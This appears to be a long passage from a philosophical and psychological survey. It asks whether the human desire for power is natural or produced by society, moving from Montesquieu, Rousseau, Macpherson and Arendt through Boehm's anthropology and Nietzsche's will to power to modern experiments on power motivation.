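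## Is the endless desire for power natural, or does society produce it?

Callicles wanted his desires to grow without limit, and Hobbes thought everyone's desires go on until death. Both believed they were describing human nature, but several later writers thought Hobbes had described only the people of his own society. If they are right, people living under other institutions may lack the desire for ever more power, or have no good reason to act on it.

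### People before society

The French jurist Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), imagined people before society existed. He thought they would feel weak and run from every shadow. Each would believe himself inferior to the others, so nobody would attack anybody, and peace would be the first law of nature. He therefore thought Hobbes was wrong to claim that people naturally want to subdue one another. He added that the idea of dominion "depends on so many other notions" that it could not be the first to occur to anyone.

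This is a fair objection to the Athenian envoys, who said that people rule by nature wherever they can, but it weakens Hobbes's argument less. Two people who want the same cave can fight over it without any idea of dominion, and the winner can then fear that the loser will come back. Hobbes's moderates attack out of this kind of fear, which he calls diffidence, rather than a desire to rule.

Like Hobbes, Montesquieu thought that people in the state of nature would be afraid, but he expected them to run away at first and then seek each other's company once they noticed that everyone was just as frightened. Running away makes sense for someone with nothing to leave behind, but a man who has planted a field, like the one in Hobbes's example, would lose his harvest. Hobbes had pointed out that people lock their doors even in a country with laws. Montesquieu replied that society gives people their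 reasons for attacking others and defending themselves.

Montesquieu argues that war begins with society. Once people live together, he says, they lose their sense of weakness, nations fight each other, and individuals try to turn the advantages of society to their own profit. But if people start fighting as soon as they feel strong, feeling weak may have kept them peaceful before, and the desire to get the better of others may have existed before society did.

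### Comparison and dependence

Rousseau gave a fuller account of how society could produce the endless desire for power in *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality Among Men* (1755). He complained that philosophers who claimed to describe natural man had "described the social man". He said his own account was conjecture, not history.

Rousseau's natural people wander alone in the forest and want only food, sleep and sometimes a mate. They have *amour de soi*, the concern for self-preservation that every animal has, but not *amour-propre*, the wish to stand higher than other people, which he thought could arise only in society. In Rousseau's view, Hobbes wrongly included in self-preservation "a multitude of passions which are the work of society". Without those passions, Rousseau argued, people who look after themselves do each other very little harm.

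In Rousseau's account, the passions develop in stages. Families build huts near each other and meet to sing and dance around a large tree. The best singer or the strongest man gets the most attention, and soon everyone wants some. An insult then hurts more than a blow, and revenge makes people cruel. Even so, he thought this was the happiest period in human history, because each person could still do his own work without help.

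In Rousseau's account, farming and metalworking ended people's independence, because farmers and smiths came to rely on each other for iron and grain. People divided the land, and the stronger and cleverer became rich. Rousseau says that "insatiable ambition" followed, driven less by real need than by the desire to surpass others.

Comparison can explain why such a desire has no limit. A farmer who wants 20 sacks of grain can stop when she has 20. But if she and her neighbour each want one sack more than the other, they can never both be satisfied, however large the harvest. When she has 20, he needs 21, and then she needs 22. Rousseau thought people's wants had stopped being modest, so he could explain the desire without Hobbes's appeal to insecurity.

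Rousseau argues that dependence makes it worthwhile to rule other people. In the forest, a man driven from one tree can go to another. Anyone who wanted to make him gather food would have to watch him all day and tie him up before going to sleep, which is more trouble than gathering it without him. Once all the land has owners, a man without any must work for the rich or steal from them. The rich then discover the pleasure of command and use their slaves to acquire more. The result is a state of war much like Hobbes's, but it comes after property rather than before it.

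Rousseau therefore defends two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people do not desire power unless certain institutions produce the desire. His argument about comparison with others is meant to support this claim. The second is that institutions determine whether acting on that desire is worthwhile, and his argument about dependence is meant to support it. If the second claim is true, ambitious people living in a forest could still have no masters, because none of them would depend on another.

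Rousseau's claim that the first humans lived alone in the forest is the weakest part of his account. The anthropologist Boehm (1999) points out in *Hierarchy in the Forest* that the three African great apes, which share a fairly recent ancestor with humans, all have marked hierarchies. Humans have probably always lived in groups, so if people start comparing themselves with others when they live near each other, they have probably always done so. A passion that appears in every human society is natural in the ordinary sense, even if a child raised alone would not have it.

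Hobbes also has a reply to the charge that he described people already shaped by society. He wanted to know what would happen to his own contemporaries if their government collapsed, as it did in the 1640s, so he did not need to describe the first humans. But this reply makes his conclusion less general, since people from a different society might behave differently without a government.

### The market society

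The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson agreed that Hobbes had described people as shaped by society, and asked which society had shaped them. In *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962), he argued that Hobbes's argument holds only in a "possessive market society". *Possessive individualism* (2011), a summary of Macpherson's theory, lists this as one of three models of society, along with customary or status society and simple market society.

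In a customary society, custom or authority settles what work people do and what they get for it. Macpherson meant this model to cover ancient empires, feudal kingdoms and tribes. A feudal lord may fight another lord, but a peasant with a fixed strip of land cannot rise far and need not worry that his neighbour will outdo him. In a simple market society, people choose their work and sell what they make, but they do not sell their labour. Macpherson used this model to make the contrast clearer and did not think it matched any real society.

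In a possessive market society, land and labour are also for sale. Nobody's work or income is fixed in advance, the law enforces contracts, and everyone calculates his own advantage. Some people want more than they have, and some have more skill, energy or property than others.

Macpherson's argument depends mainly on the sale of labour. Suppose Tom, a weaver, makes 10 yards of cloth a week and sells them for 2 coins each. He needs 15 of his 20 coins to support his family and does not want to get richer. In a simple market, his ambitious neighbour Will can weave for longer hours, but one man's extra cloth hardly changes the price.

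Once labour is for sale, Will can hire 20 people who own no looms. He pays each of them 12 coins a week to make 10 yards of cloth. The extra cloth pushes the price down to 1.40 coins a yard. Ignoring the cost of yarn and looms, Will makes 2 coins a week from each weaver, or 40 in total. But Tom now earns only 14 coins a week, which is less than he needs. He has to work longer, hire people himself, or give up his loom and work for Will.

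Nobody has threatened Tom, but like Hobbes's moderate, he now cannot keep what he has without getting more. Macpherson thought that Hobbes must have had this kind of society in mind, because in it people can constantly take over each other's powers without destroying the peace. He found support in Hobbes's remark that a man's worth is his price.

This fills a gap in *Leviathan*, which does not explain why subjects would keep seeking power once the sovereign has made them secure. The sovereign's judges can protect Tom from robbers, but they will not protect him from Will, who has broken no law.

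Macpherson's book has lost much of its influence. Lindsay (2012), in *Possessive Individualism at 50*, thinks it was influential for only about half of its first fifty years, partly because John Dunn, Quentin Skinner and others criticised its readings of Hobbes and other writers. The most important reply to its argument about Hobbes is that he does not need to assume a market, because scarcity, rough equality and insecurity are enough to explain the endless desire for power.

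The reply seems right about the state of nature. Anne and Ben, the two farmers who armed because each thought the other might, hired nobody and sold no land. Alcibiades and Machiavelli had already traced the pursuit of power to insecurity in the Athenian empire and early Rome, neither of which was a possessive market society. Hobbes's remark about a man's price proves little, because his examples are a general in wartime and a judge in peacetime, not a hired weaver.

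Macpherson could answer that in Athens and Rome only cities and nobles competed in this way, while Hobbes was writing about all mankind. This is a good answer to Hobbes's broadest statements, but to explain a war he needs only enough dangerous people to frighten the rest. A rival with a much faster loom might also ruin Tom peacefully without hiring anyone, so even peaceful ruin doesn't require a market in labour.

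Macpherson's model also assumes that some people want more than they have. It explains how their ambition forces contented people like Tom to compete, but not why Will was ambitious to begin with. It therefore supports the payoff thesis much better than it supports the absence thesis.

### Endless wealth and endless power

Hannah Arendt also connected Hobbes with the rise of a property-owning middle class, but she was mainly interested in empires. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she calls him the true philosopher of the bourgeoisie because he realised that the endless acquisition of wealth "can be guaranteed only by the seizure of power". The philosopher Eva von Redecker explains in *Autoritäre Akkumulation* (2021) that Arendt's criticism is unusual because most critics of *Leviathan* object to the sovereign's excessive authority, while Arendt objected to the constant accumulation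 of power, which she thought was unstoppable and would eventually destroy itself.

Arendt, who had the European empires of the late nineteenth century in mind, starts from the difference between keeping property and increasing it. A landowner who wants to keep his estate needs a court and a sheriff, but an investor who wants his fortune to grow forever will eventually run out of opportunities at home. He will then put his money into mines and railways abroad, where his own country's courts have no authority, and want his government to extend its power to protect them. The new possessions create more opportunities for investment and new frontiers to defend.

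Some conquests probably did happen this way. But "only" is too strong, because an investor can also rely on treaties, insurance or the courts of the country where he invests. The argument also has a difficulty as a reading of Hobbes, who lists an "insatiable appetite" for enlarging dominion among the diseases of a commonwealth in chapter 29 of *Leviathan*. He says that conquests are often a burden, and that a state may be safer losing them than keeping them.

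Arendt's defenders can reply that Hobbes's premises justify seeking more power than he advises. He says in chapter 13 that kings face each other like gladiators, with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another. If insecurity gives a householder a reason to add to his power, it seems to give a king one too. But the king's reason would then be fear of other kings, which he would have even if his subjects had no interest in getting richer.

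### Chiefs who cannot command

Peoples who own little and buy no land or labour provide a better test of whether property and markets produce the desire for power. The French anthropologist Pierre Clastres, who wrote about several such peoples, objects in *Society Against the State* (1989) to calling them societies without a state, because this implies that they lack something every society should have. He thought they were keeping the state away on purpose.

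*Faithless, Lawless, and Kingless*, an essay on Pierre Clastres's work, says that he wrote mainly about the peoples of the South American tropical forest, including the nomadic Guayaki and the farming Tupi-Guarani. Their chiefs had several duties but no authority to enforce anything. Singing to the Plants' *Pierre Clastres* (2009) quotes his stronger claim that such a society puts all its efforts into "preventing its chief from becoming a chief", and that this can go as far as murder.

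People can resist the state without ever having seen one, because the state, as Clastres understood it, is a relation of power rather than a thing like the White House or the Kremlin (Barbosa, 2017, *The Anthropology of Pierre Clastres*). They can recognise and resist this relation as soon as one of them begins to give the others orders.

One of his examples, from outside South America, is the Apache war leader Geronimo. Mexican soldiers had killed Geronimo's family and many others, and the Apaches followed him to take revenge. Once they had it, most of them considered the matter finished. Geronimo still wanted to fight and spent years trying to persuade them, but he could seldom get more than a few men to join him.

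Clastres's evidence also fits a more mundane explanation. Chiefs may have been weak because nobody in a poor and mobile group could store enough food to feed guards. If so, people would not have needed to do anything to stop a chief from ruling them.

### Keeping would-be dominators down

Boehm, Barclay and colleagues (1993) set out to decide between these explanations in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, using a survey of anthropologists' reports about small societies around the world, including foragers, gardeners and herders. Earlier researchers had mostly explained equality by automatic causes. For example, nomads cannot carry much property, herders can lose their cattle, and in some gardening societies "big men" regularly rise and fall.

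Each of these causes may well matter in some of the societies, but none applies to all of them. All the societies do have fairly small local groups whose members disapprove of anyone who acts like a boss. Boehm and colleagues conclude that the followers deliberately dominate their leaders, and call this a reverse dominance hierarchy.

The clearest evidence comes from extreme cases. In parts of Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, people killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura, also in Australia, got rid of a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic by handing him over to a vengeance party from another people. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders, and the !Kung of southern Africa sometimes execute "extremely aggressive men". Among the Hadza of East Africa, a person who has had enough of someone can kill him by stealth,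 with little risk.

Boehm acknowledges that the survey had to rest on "slim ethnographic evidence" and that equality among foragers often applies more to men than to women. The survey did leave out some doubtful cases, such as the Gebusi of New Guinea, who kill people they believe to be sorcerers. The victims are often unusually aggressive, but the anthropologist who studied the Gebusi did not think they chose them for that reason.

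Boehm's evidence supports Rousseau and Clastres in one respect. He thinks humans lived more or less as equals for thousands of generations, until about twelve thousand years ago, and that chiefdoms began to spread only about five thousand years ago. If that is right, human nature does not make powerful rulers inevitable.

But if people need to kill men for trying to dominate them, some men must try. Boehm himself concludes that domination comes quite naturally to humans, and that equality lasts only as long as the weak keep combining against the strong. Some of the weak would presumably dominate the rest if they could.

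The killings alone do not show how common this desire is. Some of the victims may have been violent or bad-tempered men who had no interest in ruling anyone, and one would-be tyrant in each generation could be enough to sustain the custom. The evidence fits both Hobbes's view that a few people enjoy conquest and Machiavelli's view that most people only want not to be dominated.

Boehm's evidence does count against Hobbes's claim about defence. The rough equality that leads to war in Hobbes's account protects people from domination in the bands Boehm describes, which seem to have kept their ambitious members in check for a very long time. Hobbes could reply that a band that acts together to execute offenders is itself a common power. If so, a common power does not have to be a sovereign whom everyone else obeys.

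### Missing desire or missing opportunity

Suppose a hunter would gain 10 by bullying the others into giving him the best meat, and lose 200 if they killed him. If the chance of being killed is 10 per cent, bullying leaves him 10 worse off on average, so he does better to share. If bodyguards reduce the chance to 2 per cent, bullying leaves him 6 better off on average, even though he wants the meat no more than before.

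Boehm's evidence fits this payoff thesis well. A band can easily kill a bully who has no guards, and Geronimo could not fight a long war because nobody had to follow him. The evidence fits the absence thesis much less well, at least in the form that traces the desire for power to property or the market. Men tried to dominate others even in societies with no market in land, few possessions and hardly any wage labour.

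The rise of chiefs and kings after farming began fits both explanations. Farmers had stores of grain that an ambitious man could seize and use to pay guards, so the payoff thesis would predict such rulers. Farmers also had larger and more visible differences in wealth, which Rousseau would expect to make people more ambitious. Both changes came together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

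A weaker form of the absence thesis could still be true. A man who bullies his band for a larger share of meat wants some power, but not necessarily endless power, and the others may kill him before anyone finds out how much would have satisfied him. Children who see what happens to such men may grow up wanting less power, not just hiding their desire for it. In a market, by contrast, a trader can always earn more and find someone richer to compare himself with, so a limited ambition might become unlimited, much as Mill's miser came to love money for its own sake. The anthropological reports cannot rule this out, because they record what people did and not how much power they wanted.

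Hobbes could accept the payoff thesis fairly easily, since his sovereign exists to make attacks unprofitable. But he would have to give up the idea that moderate people can protect themselves only by conquering others or submitting to a ruler. Boehm's foragers could instead join with the rest of the band against anyone who tried to take charge.

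## What did Nietzsche mean by calling will to power a basic drive?

Boehm's foragers killed men who wanted power, but nobody knows what those men wanted it for. Hobbes would probably have looked for a purpose, such as safety or a larger share of the food. The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) thought that living things strive for power without needing a further purpose, and he called this striving will to power. In section 13 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he warns psychologists not to treat self-preservation as the basic instinct. He says that a living thing "seeks above all to discharge its strength" and that self-preservation is only one of the most frequent results.

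Hobbes thinks a householder seeks power because she needs it to live, whereas Nietzsche thinks she wants to use her power and usually survives as a result. If Nietzsche is right, a sovereign who makes people safe only leaves them free to seek power in other ways, which would explain why subjects in a well-governed country might still want more power.

### The books and the notebooks

Section 13 gives only one argument, that a good theory uses as few principles as possible. If creatures mostly survive by using their strength, a separate instinct for survival is unnecessary. But a follower of Hobbes could use the same argument to claim that will to power is unnecessary, since creatures that want to survive will mostly use their strength. Deciding between the two views requires cases in which using strength does not help a creature survive.

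Nietzsche points to such cases in section 349 of *The Gay Science*, which he added to the book in 1887. He says that the basic instinct of life aims at "the expansion of power" and often risks or even sacrifices self-preservation (translation quoted in Grosse Wiesmann 2013, *Spinoza's Conatus and Nietzsche's Will to Power*). Such cases count against treating self-preservation as the basic drive, but they do not show that power should take its place. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies, and biologists explain this by the offspring it leaves, without appealing to power.

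In the same section, Nietzsche calls the Darwinian struggle for existence an exception, and suggests that scientists believed in it because their ancestors were poor and knew how hard it was to survive. He thought the Dutch philosopher Spinoza treated self-preservation as basic because he had tuberculosis. Even if Nietzsche was right about their motives, their theories could still be true.

Elsewhere, Nietzsche extends the idea to people who seem uninterested in power. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, which *To Live or Not to Live* (Zhao, 2017) compares with *Leviathan*, Zarathustra finds "the will to be master" even in those who serve. He thinks a servant obeys someone stronger so that he can be master of someone weaker. The second essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) applies the idea to customs and institutions. Nietzsche argues that whoever gets control of an old practice, such as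 punishment, gives it a new purpose, so its present use does not reveal why it began. If the same is true of the desire for power, the fact that power is useful now does not show that people first wanted it because it was useful.

Nietzsche also finds will to power in kindness. In section 13 of *The Gay Science*, he says that people feel their power both when they help others and when they hurt them, but that hurting is seldom as pleasant as helping. Hurting others is a sign that "we still lack power", and it exposes us to revenge, scorn and punishment. The third essay of the *Genealogy* describes the "small superiority" that people enjoy when they do good to someone. Nietzsche thought priests who prescribed charity to unhappy people were giving them a small dose of power.

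Nietzsche's most sweeping statement of the idea comes from a notebook, where he wrote that the world is will to power "and nothing besides". His sister and his friend Heinrich Köselitz ended *The Will to Power*, which they compiled from his notes after his death, with this passage. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy* reports that Mazzino Montinari, a leading scholar of the notebooks, showed that Nietzsche had discarded it by the spring of 1887. A note may record an idea that its author was only trying out, so it is weaker evidence of what he believed than a book he chose to publish.

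His late books also contain remarks that do not fit the sweeping version. In *The Antichrist*, he says that there is decline wherever will to power is lacking. If it can be lacking, it cannot be what everything consists of or what drives every action. When he reviews his earlier books in *Ecce Homo*, he says almost nothing about will to power.

### An offer of success without effort

Suppose a doctor named Ines has spent two years looking for a cure for a disease when a stranger gives her the formula. Nobody will oppose her using it. If Ines wanted her training, laboratory and funding only as means to a cure, she has lost nothing. The formula saves her years of work, and she can use those resources on the next disease. But if she has a drive for power that needs resistance, the gift will disappoint her, because she also wanted to overcome the difficulties of finding the cure herself.

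Suppose the cure is worth 100 to her and the effort of finding it herself would subtract 30. If power is only a means, the formula is worth 100 and finding the cure herself is worth 70. If she also values overcoming the difficulties at 20, finding it herself is worth 90, so she should take the formula but will feel some regret. If she values overcoming them at 50, finding it herself is worth 120, and she might accept the formula only for her patients' sake. So her accepting it does not show that she wanted power only as a means. We would have to know whether she felt afterwards that she had missed something.

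She might also be disappointed that she will not become famous. Suppose the stranger lets her take all the credit. She may still regret that she cannot think of herself as the one who found the cure, and Hobbes could call this a wish for glory. The offer therefore distinguishes Nietzsche's view from Hobbes's account of moderate people, but less clearly from his account of people who love glory.

A different offer better separates the person who enjoys contemplating his own superior power from the person who needs resistance. Suppose each is offered a ring that would make everyone obey him immediately and forever. The first should be delighted with it, while the second should soon be bored because nobody would resist him.

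### How interpreters read him

Bernard Reginster takes will to power to be a drive to overcome resistance, which means wanting the resistance as well as the victory. On this reading, we would expect both Ines's disappointment and the boredom of the ring's owner. Reginster relies partly on *The Antichrist*, where Nietzsche defines happiness as the feeling "that power is growing, that resistance is overcome". Reginster also cites parts of *Beyond Good and Evil* and the *Genealogy*, but much of his evidence comes from the notebooks, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Nietzsche*.

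Reginster thinks Nietzsche was answering Arthur Schopenhauer, who argued that life is mostly suffering because we are always striving for what we lack. On this reading, if people want obstacles, then meeting them is part of getting what they want, and a life of striving can be good.

This kind of striving has no natural end, but it does not support the accumulation claim. A chess player who keeps improving needs better opponents, and against a weak one she may give away a rook, reducing her power to win so that she has something to overcome. Hobbes's moderates would never give up their weapons for that reason.

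John Richardson reads will to power as a feature of every drive rather than as a separate drive with its own object. Katsafanas (2013) explains in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology* that a drive is a disposition that affects what a person finds valuable. In Richardson's view, each drive tends to extend its own activity and to make the other drives serve it. This reading fits well with section 6 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, where Nietzsche says that every drive would like to be the "legitimate lord" of all the others, and that each has at some time used philosophy for its own purposes.

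For example, a woman's love of music may take over her ambition and her thrift, so that she now wants to be famous only as a cellist and saves only for a better cello. Her love of music has gained power, but its aim is still music. On this reading, an easy success disappoints only if it leaves the drive with less to do. The cellist would welcome a free cello, since she could play more, but not a machine that played for her. Ines might be glad of the formula if she loves treating patients, and sorry if she loves research.

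Maudemarie Clark gives will to power a smaller role. She argues that in most of the published passages it is an idea about human psychology, and that a desire for power can be one desire among others. The main obstacle to her reading is section 36 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, where Nietzsche argues that everything in the world is will to power. But his argument is conditional on certain assumptions, including that the will is a cause, which Clark points out he rejects in other books. She thinks he was deliberately projecting his own values onto nature, as he accuses the Stoics of doing in section 9.

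If Clark is right, some people in Ines's position will be disappointed and others will not. That seems true of the people we meet, but it also means that will to power is not the basic drive of all living things.

Paul Katsafanas defends a much stronger claim, that power is an aim built into action. An aim is built into an activity if someone without the aim is not really doing the activity. For example, someone who moves chess pieces without trying to checkmate anybody is not really playing chess. Katsafanas thinks that drives motivate all our actions and that drives aim at activity, which means finding and overcoming resistance. If so, everyone who acts seeks power, whatever else they want. *The Nietzschean Self*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls this a "rather incredible claim".

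Watching a silly comedy on television seems to be a counterexample. Katsafanas replies that a viewer still has to pay attention, stay upright on the couch and resist the wish to do something else. In a review of Katsafanas's *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, Silk imagines a viewer who is lying down and does not mind if his eyes close. Silk adds that even if some resistance remains, it would be odd to say that the viewer was aiming to overcome it. This seems right, since a man who walks to the shop for milk overcomes friction at every step without aiming to.

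Katsafanas also argues that a small action can be part of a larger one that does aim at resistance, as moving a pen is part of writing a difficult paper. Silk objects that this makes the claim too easy to prove. Everyone must face some difficulties in living, and every action is part of living, so every action would aim at power.

Katsafanas then argues that we are committed to seeking as much power as possible, because we approve of an aim that lies behind everything we do. Silk replies that a person can approve of making money without approving of making as much as she can. This reply also applies against the accumulation claim, since something can be worth wanting without being worth having in unlimited amounts.

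### Spinoza's striving

Spinoza (1632–1677) held a position between Hobbes's and Nietzsche's. He argued in the *Ethics* that each thing strives, as far as it can, to persevere in its being, and that this striving is the thing's actual essence. So a person does not first exist and then seek power as a means to keep existing. As Grosse Wiesmann explains, each thing is a particular power, which exists only in the effects it produces. Preserving itself means continuing to produce effects, which may involve a great deal of change.

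She argues that preserving power and increasing it therefore go together. A being that remembers past dangers and expects future ones will understand that it is safest if its power grows. This is close to Hobbes, but for Spinoza the growing power is part of what a person is, not a set of tools the person could put down.

Nietzsche knew that Spinoza wrote about increasing our power as well as preserving ourselves. In 1881, after reading about Spinoza in Kuno Fischer's history of philosophy, he wrote excitedly to a friend that he had found a precursor. He later copied from Fischer the sentence that we do everything "to preserve and to increase our power". But when he discusses Spinoza in *Beyond Good and Evil*, he mentions only self-preservation, which makes his own view look more original than it was.

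Spinoza would give a different answer about Ines. He thought joy is the passage to a greater power of acting, and he counted understanding among a person's greatest powers. If the stranger's formula works but she doesn't know why, her own power has hardly grown. If the stranger also explains it clearly enough for her to understand it in an afternoon, she has gained almost everything she was working for. Reginster's Nietzsche would still think she had missed something, because she met so little resistance.

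Spinoza's view also gives little support to the domination claim. He wrote that nothing is more useful to a person than other people who live by reason. Someone who gains power by understanding more can make her neighbours more useful to her by teaching them, without having to rule them.

### An explanation or a new name?

In section 11 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche makes fun of Immanuel Kant for saying that we can make certain judgements because we have a faculty for making them. He compares Kant to the doctor in a Molière play who says that opium makes people sleep because it contains a sleep-inducing power. The same criticism might apply to explaining behaviour by a will to power.

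Nietzsche's examples of will to power include harm, kindness, command and obedience, so very little behaviour could count against him. Alcibiades, for instance, wanted to invade Sicily, while Nicias wanted to stay at home. Saying that Alcibiades wanted power and Nicias wanted power over his own impulses explains neither man's choice, because the same theory would have fitted if they had changed places. Hobbes's cautious householder also fits the theory. Zhao argues that, from Nietzsche's point of view, her desire for power is just a weak expression of will to power, because it aims only at her own life and comfort.

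Some of Nietzsche's more specific claims do explain things, because they could be false. If hurting people is a sign that we lack power, then a manager who feels secure in her position should bully her staff less than one who fears losing hers. If people want resistance, they should often choose a harder task when an easier one would bring the same result. People do climb mountains that have a cable car, and solve crosswords when they could look up the answers on the back page. But hardly anyone would rather repair a leaking tap than have it stop by itself. These examples suggest that people do want to overcome resistance, but that the desire is stronger in some activities and some people than in others. Psychologists have since tried to measure how much people want power, and whether they want it for its own sake.

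Even if everyone wanted power above all else, it would not follow that power is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this inference to Mill's attempt to show that happiness is desirable because people desire it. If people hear something, it must be audible, but people can desire things they ought not to desire. A pessimist like Schopenhauer could agree that we all strive for power and conclude that this striving makes the world so terrible.

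### Poets, conquerors and disorder

After the Second World War, many readers thought Nietzsche had taught that might makes right. The philosopher Walter Kaufmann disagreed, arguing that the power Nietzsche praised was mostly self-control and the creation of great works. Good evidence supports this reading. Nietzsche's favourite examples of higher human beings were Goethe, Beethoven, Napoleon and himself, and of these only Napoleon commanded an army. He called philosophy "the most spiritual Will to Power", and his remarks about kindness suggest that hurting people is usually a poor way to feel powerful.

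Reginster's reading gives another reason to prefer art. Xenophon's Hiero could not enjoy his subjects' praise because they were too frightened to withhold it. Frightening an audience does not improve a bad line of poetry, so a tyrant who wants resistance might do better to write poems.

But Kaufmann made Nietzsche seem gentler than he was. In section 259 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche says that life tries to "grow, spread, seize, become predominant", and that exploitation belongs to the nature of living things. Richardson distinguishes tyranny, in which one drive wipes out another, from mastery, in which the stronger drive lets the weaker one express itself but uses it for its own ends. He thinks Nietzsche preferred mastery but allowed for both. A free city that fights back also offers resistance, so someone who wants to overcome resistance could satisfy that desire by attacking the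 city or by writing a symphony. Silk makes a similar point about a dictator's son who has wholeheartedly adopted his father's sadistic values, since the aim of overcoming resistance does not by itself give the son a reason to stop acting on them.

The domination claim does not follow from Nietzsche's view, because people can satisfy a drive for power without ruling anyone, but his view does not rule out domination either. Whether a powerful person becomes a composer or a conqueror depends on what else she wants and what other people will let her do.

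If power is a basic drive, wanting it for its own sake also need not be a disorder. Mill's miser seems disordered because he has forgotten what money was for. Someone who wants power for no further purpose has not forgotten anything if power was never merely a means. Nietzsche even thought that caring only about survival was the symptom of distress.

A basic drive can still go wrong. Hunger is a basic drive, and some people eat themselves to death. A climber who looks for harder routes every year may be healthy, while one who keeps climbing on frostbitten feet and can't say why probably isn't. Both want to overcome resistance, but the second is harming the rest of his life.

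## Do people want power as a means or for its own sake?

Nietzsche thought a healthy person could want power for its own sake. In the decades after him, several psychologists and political writers came to see a strong desire for power as a symptom. They thought people seek power to make up for something they lack, and that power seldom provides it. Later researchers tried to measure the desire, and some have run experiments to find out why people want power.

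### Power as compensation

The Viennese doctor Alfred Adler (1870–1937), who belonged to Freud's circle until 1911, thought all children feel inferior because they are small, weak and dependent on adults, and that they try to compensate. Most do this in useful ways, such as learning a trade or making friends. But a child who feels hopelessly inferior, perhaps because of illness or neglect, may overcompensate and try to be superior to everyone. Adler thought such a person needed to become more interested in other people rather than gain more power.

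The American political scientist Harold Lasswell applied a similar idea to politics. In *Power and Personality* (1948), he described a type of person who seeks power to make up for deprivation and expects it to raise his low opinion of himself. In Lasswell's theory, such people redirect a private grievance at a public target and justify doing so as serving the public interest. For example, a boy who could never stand up to his father might grow up to attack the king in the name of the people.

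The German psychoanalyst Erich Fromm wrote *Escape from Freedom* (1941) to explain the appeal of fascism. He argued that the lust for power comes from weakness. He distinguished domination from potency, much as later writers distinguished power-over from power-to, and thought that people crave domination when they lack potency. For example, a man who cannot make anything of his own life may feel strong only when somebody else has to obey him.

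On this view, even those who crave power most want it as a means to self-respect rather than for its own sake, and it serves that purpose poorly. A minister who went into politics because his father called him worthless may find that his officials' praise does not convince him otherwise, and conclude that he needs a higher office. This would explain an endless desire for power without appealing, as Hobbes does, to the threat from other people.

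Adler, Lasswell and Fromm relied mainly on patients, life histories and observations of society, which are weak evidence for a claim about causes. A biographer who looks for an unhappy childhood in a tyrant's life will usually find something that fits, but many people with unhappy childhoods don't become tyrants. The theory is also hard to refute, because it can explain both ambition and timidity in people who were humiliated as children, the first as compensation and the second as giving up. A fair test would deprive some people of control, leave others alone, and then compare how much power each group wants.

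### Measuring the need for power

The American psychologist David McClelland treated the need for power as an ordinary motive that is stronger in some people than in others. He and his colleagues showed people pictures of everyday scenes, asked them to write a story about each, and counted how often the characters tried to influence or impress someone. They used stories because people may not know, or may not admit, how much they want power.

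*Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) uses a more recent test with 14 pictures. People answer yes or no to statements about each picture and get a score from 0 to 12 for hope for power. The paper cites earlier studies that linked a strong power motive with gambling, aggression and autocratic business decisions. It also notes McClelland's view that the motive has a helpful side, since people can gain influence by being generous.

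To test this, they showed 70 Chinese students a 20-minute film clip of prison guards punishing prisoners, and another 70 a documentary about China's wildlife and landscapes. The first group then averaged 8.6 on hope for power and the second 4.6. Each student received 10 yuan and could give some of it to a girl who had been in a car accident. When the experimenter recorded the gift, students who had seen the guards gave 5.71 yuan on average and the others 3.60. When the gift was private, they gave 2.91 and 3.14, a difference too small to mean anything.

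This suggests that students who are thinking about power use generosity to win a good reputation, which Hobbes counted as a power. But the students had just watched guards abuse prisoners, so they may instead have wanted to show that they were unlike the guards.

A high score for the need for power does not explain why someone wants power. Wang and colleagues define the motive as pleasure in influencing others together with displeasure at being influenced by them. A person can have one without the other. A cook named Karim, for example, might want to become head chef so that he can plan his own dishes without interference, or because he would enjoy deciding when the other cooks work.

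### Influence or independence

Psychologists have run experiments that offer people in Karim's position either power over others or choice in their own lives, but not both. M. Ena Inesi of London Business School and four colleagues reported six such experiments in *Power and Choice* (2011). They thought that power and choice both satisfy a need for control, so people who lack one should want more of the other.

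The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* describes some of the experiments. In one, people read a description of either a boss or an employee and imagined themselves in that role. They then considered buying glasses or ice cream from a shop with three options or a shop with fifteen. Those who had imagined being the employee were willing to drive farther or wait longer for the shop with more options. In other experiments, depriving people of choice made them express more desire for a powerful position. People with neither power nor choice were clearly dissatisfied, but once they had one, adding the other made much less difference.

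These results support a mild version of the compensation theory, since losing control made people want power. But a wider choice of ice cream could partly satisfy that desire, so it does not seem to come from the kind of lifelong wound Lasswell described. The results are also evidence against the accumulation claim, because people who already had one kind of control were less interested in gaining more.

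People imagined most of these situations, though. In a related 2012 paper, David Dubois, one of Inesi's co-authors, and his colleagues reported that larger products signal status and that people who feel powerless want larger products. Ignazio Ziano told Retraction Watch (2023) that his team could not replicate the first study in that paper. That is a reason to repeat the experiments on power and choice, though it does not show that they are wrong.

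In nine studies in Europe, the United States and India, the psychologist Joris Lammers and his colleagues asked whether people want influence or autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence. People who thought of power as autonomy wanted it more, but those who thought of it as influence did not. Giving people autonomy reduced their desire for power, while giving them influence did not. New York Magazine described one study in which people imagined a promotion that brought a better title but no more money. Most would probably turn it down, according to the magazine, which is quoted in *Pressemitteilungen & Medienberichterstattung*, a press page from the Cologne research centre C-SEB.

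If Lammers is right, Karim would stop wanting to be head chef once the owner let him run his own corner of the kitchen. An earlier survey by Lammers, answered by about a thousand highly educated readers of a Dutch magazine, also fits this view. Univers' *Power is not addictive* reports that people in senior positions wanted power less than researchers had expected. If power were addictive, the people who had experienced the most of it should have wanted it most. But a survey taken at a single time cannot show how anyone's desire changed, and the senior people may have wanted power badly until they got it.

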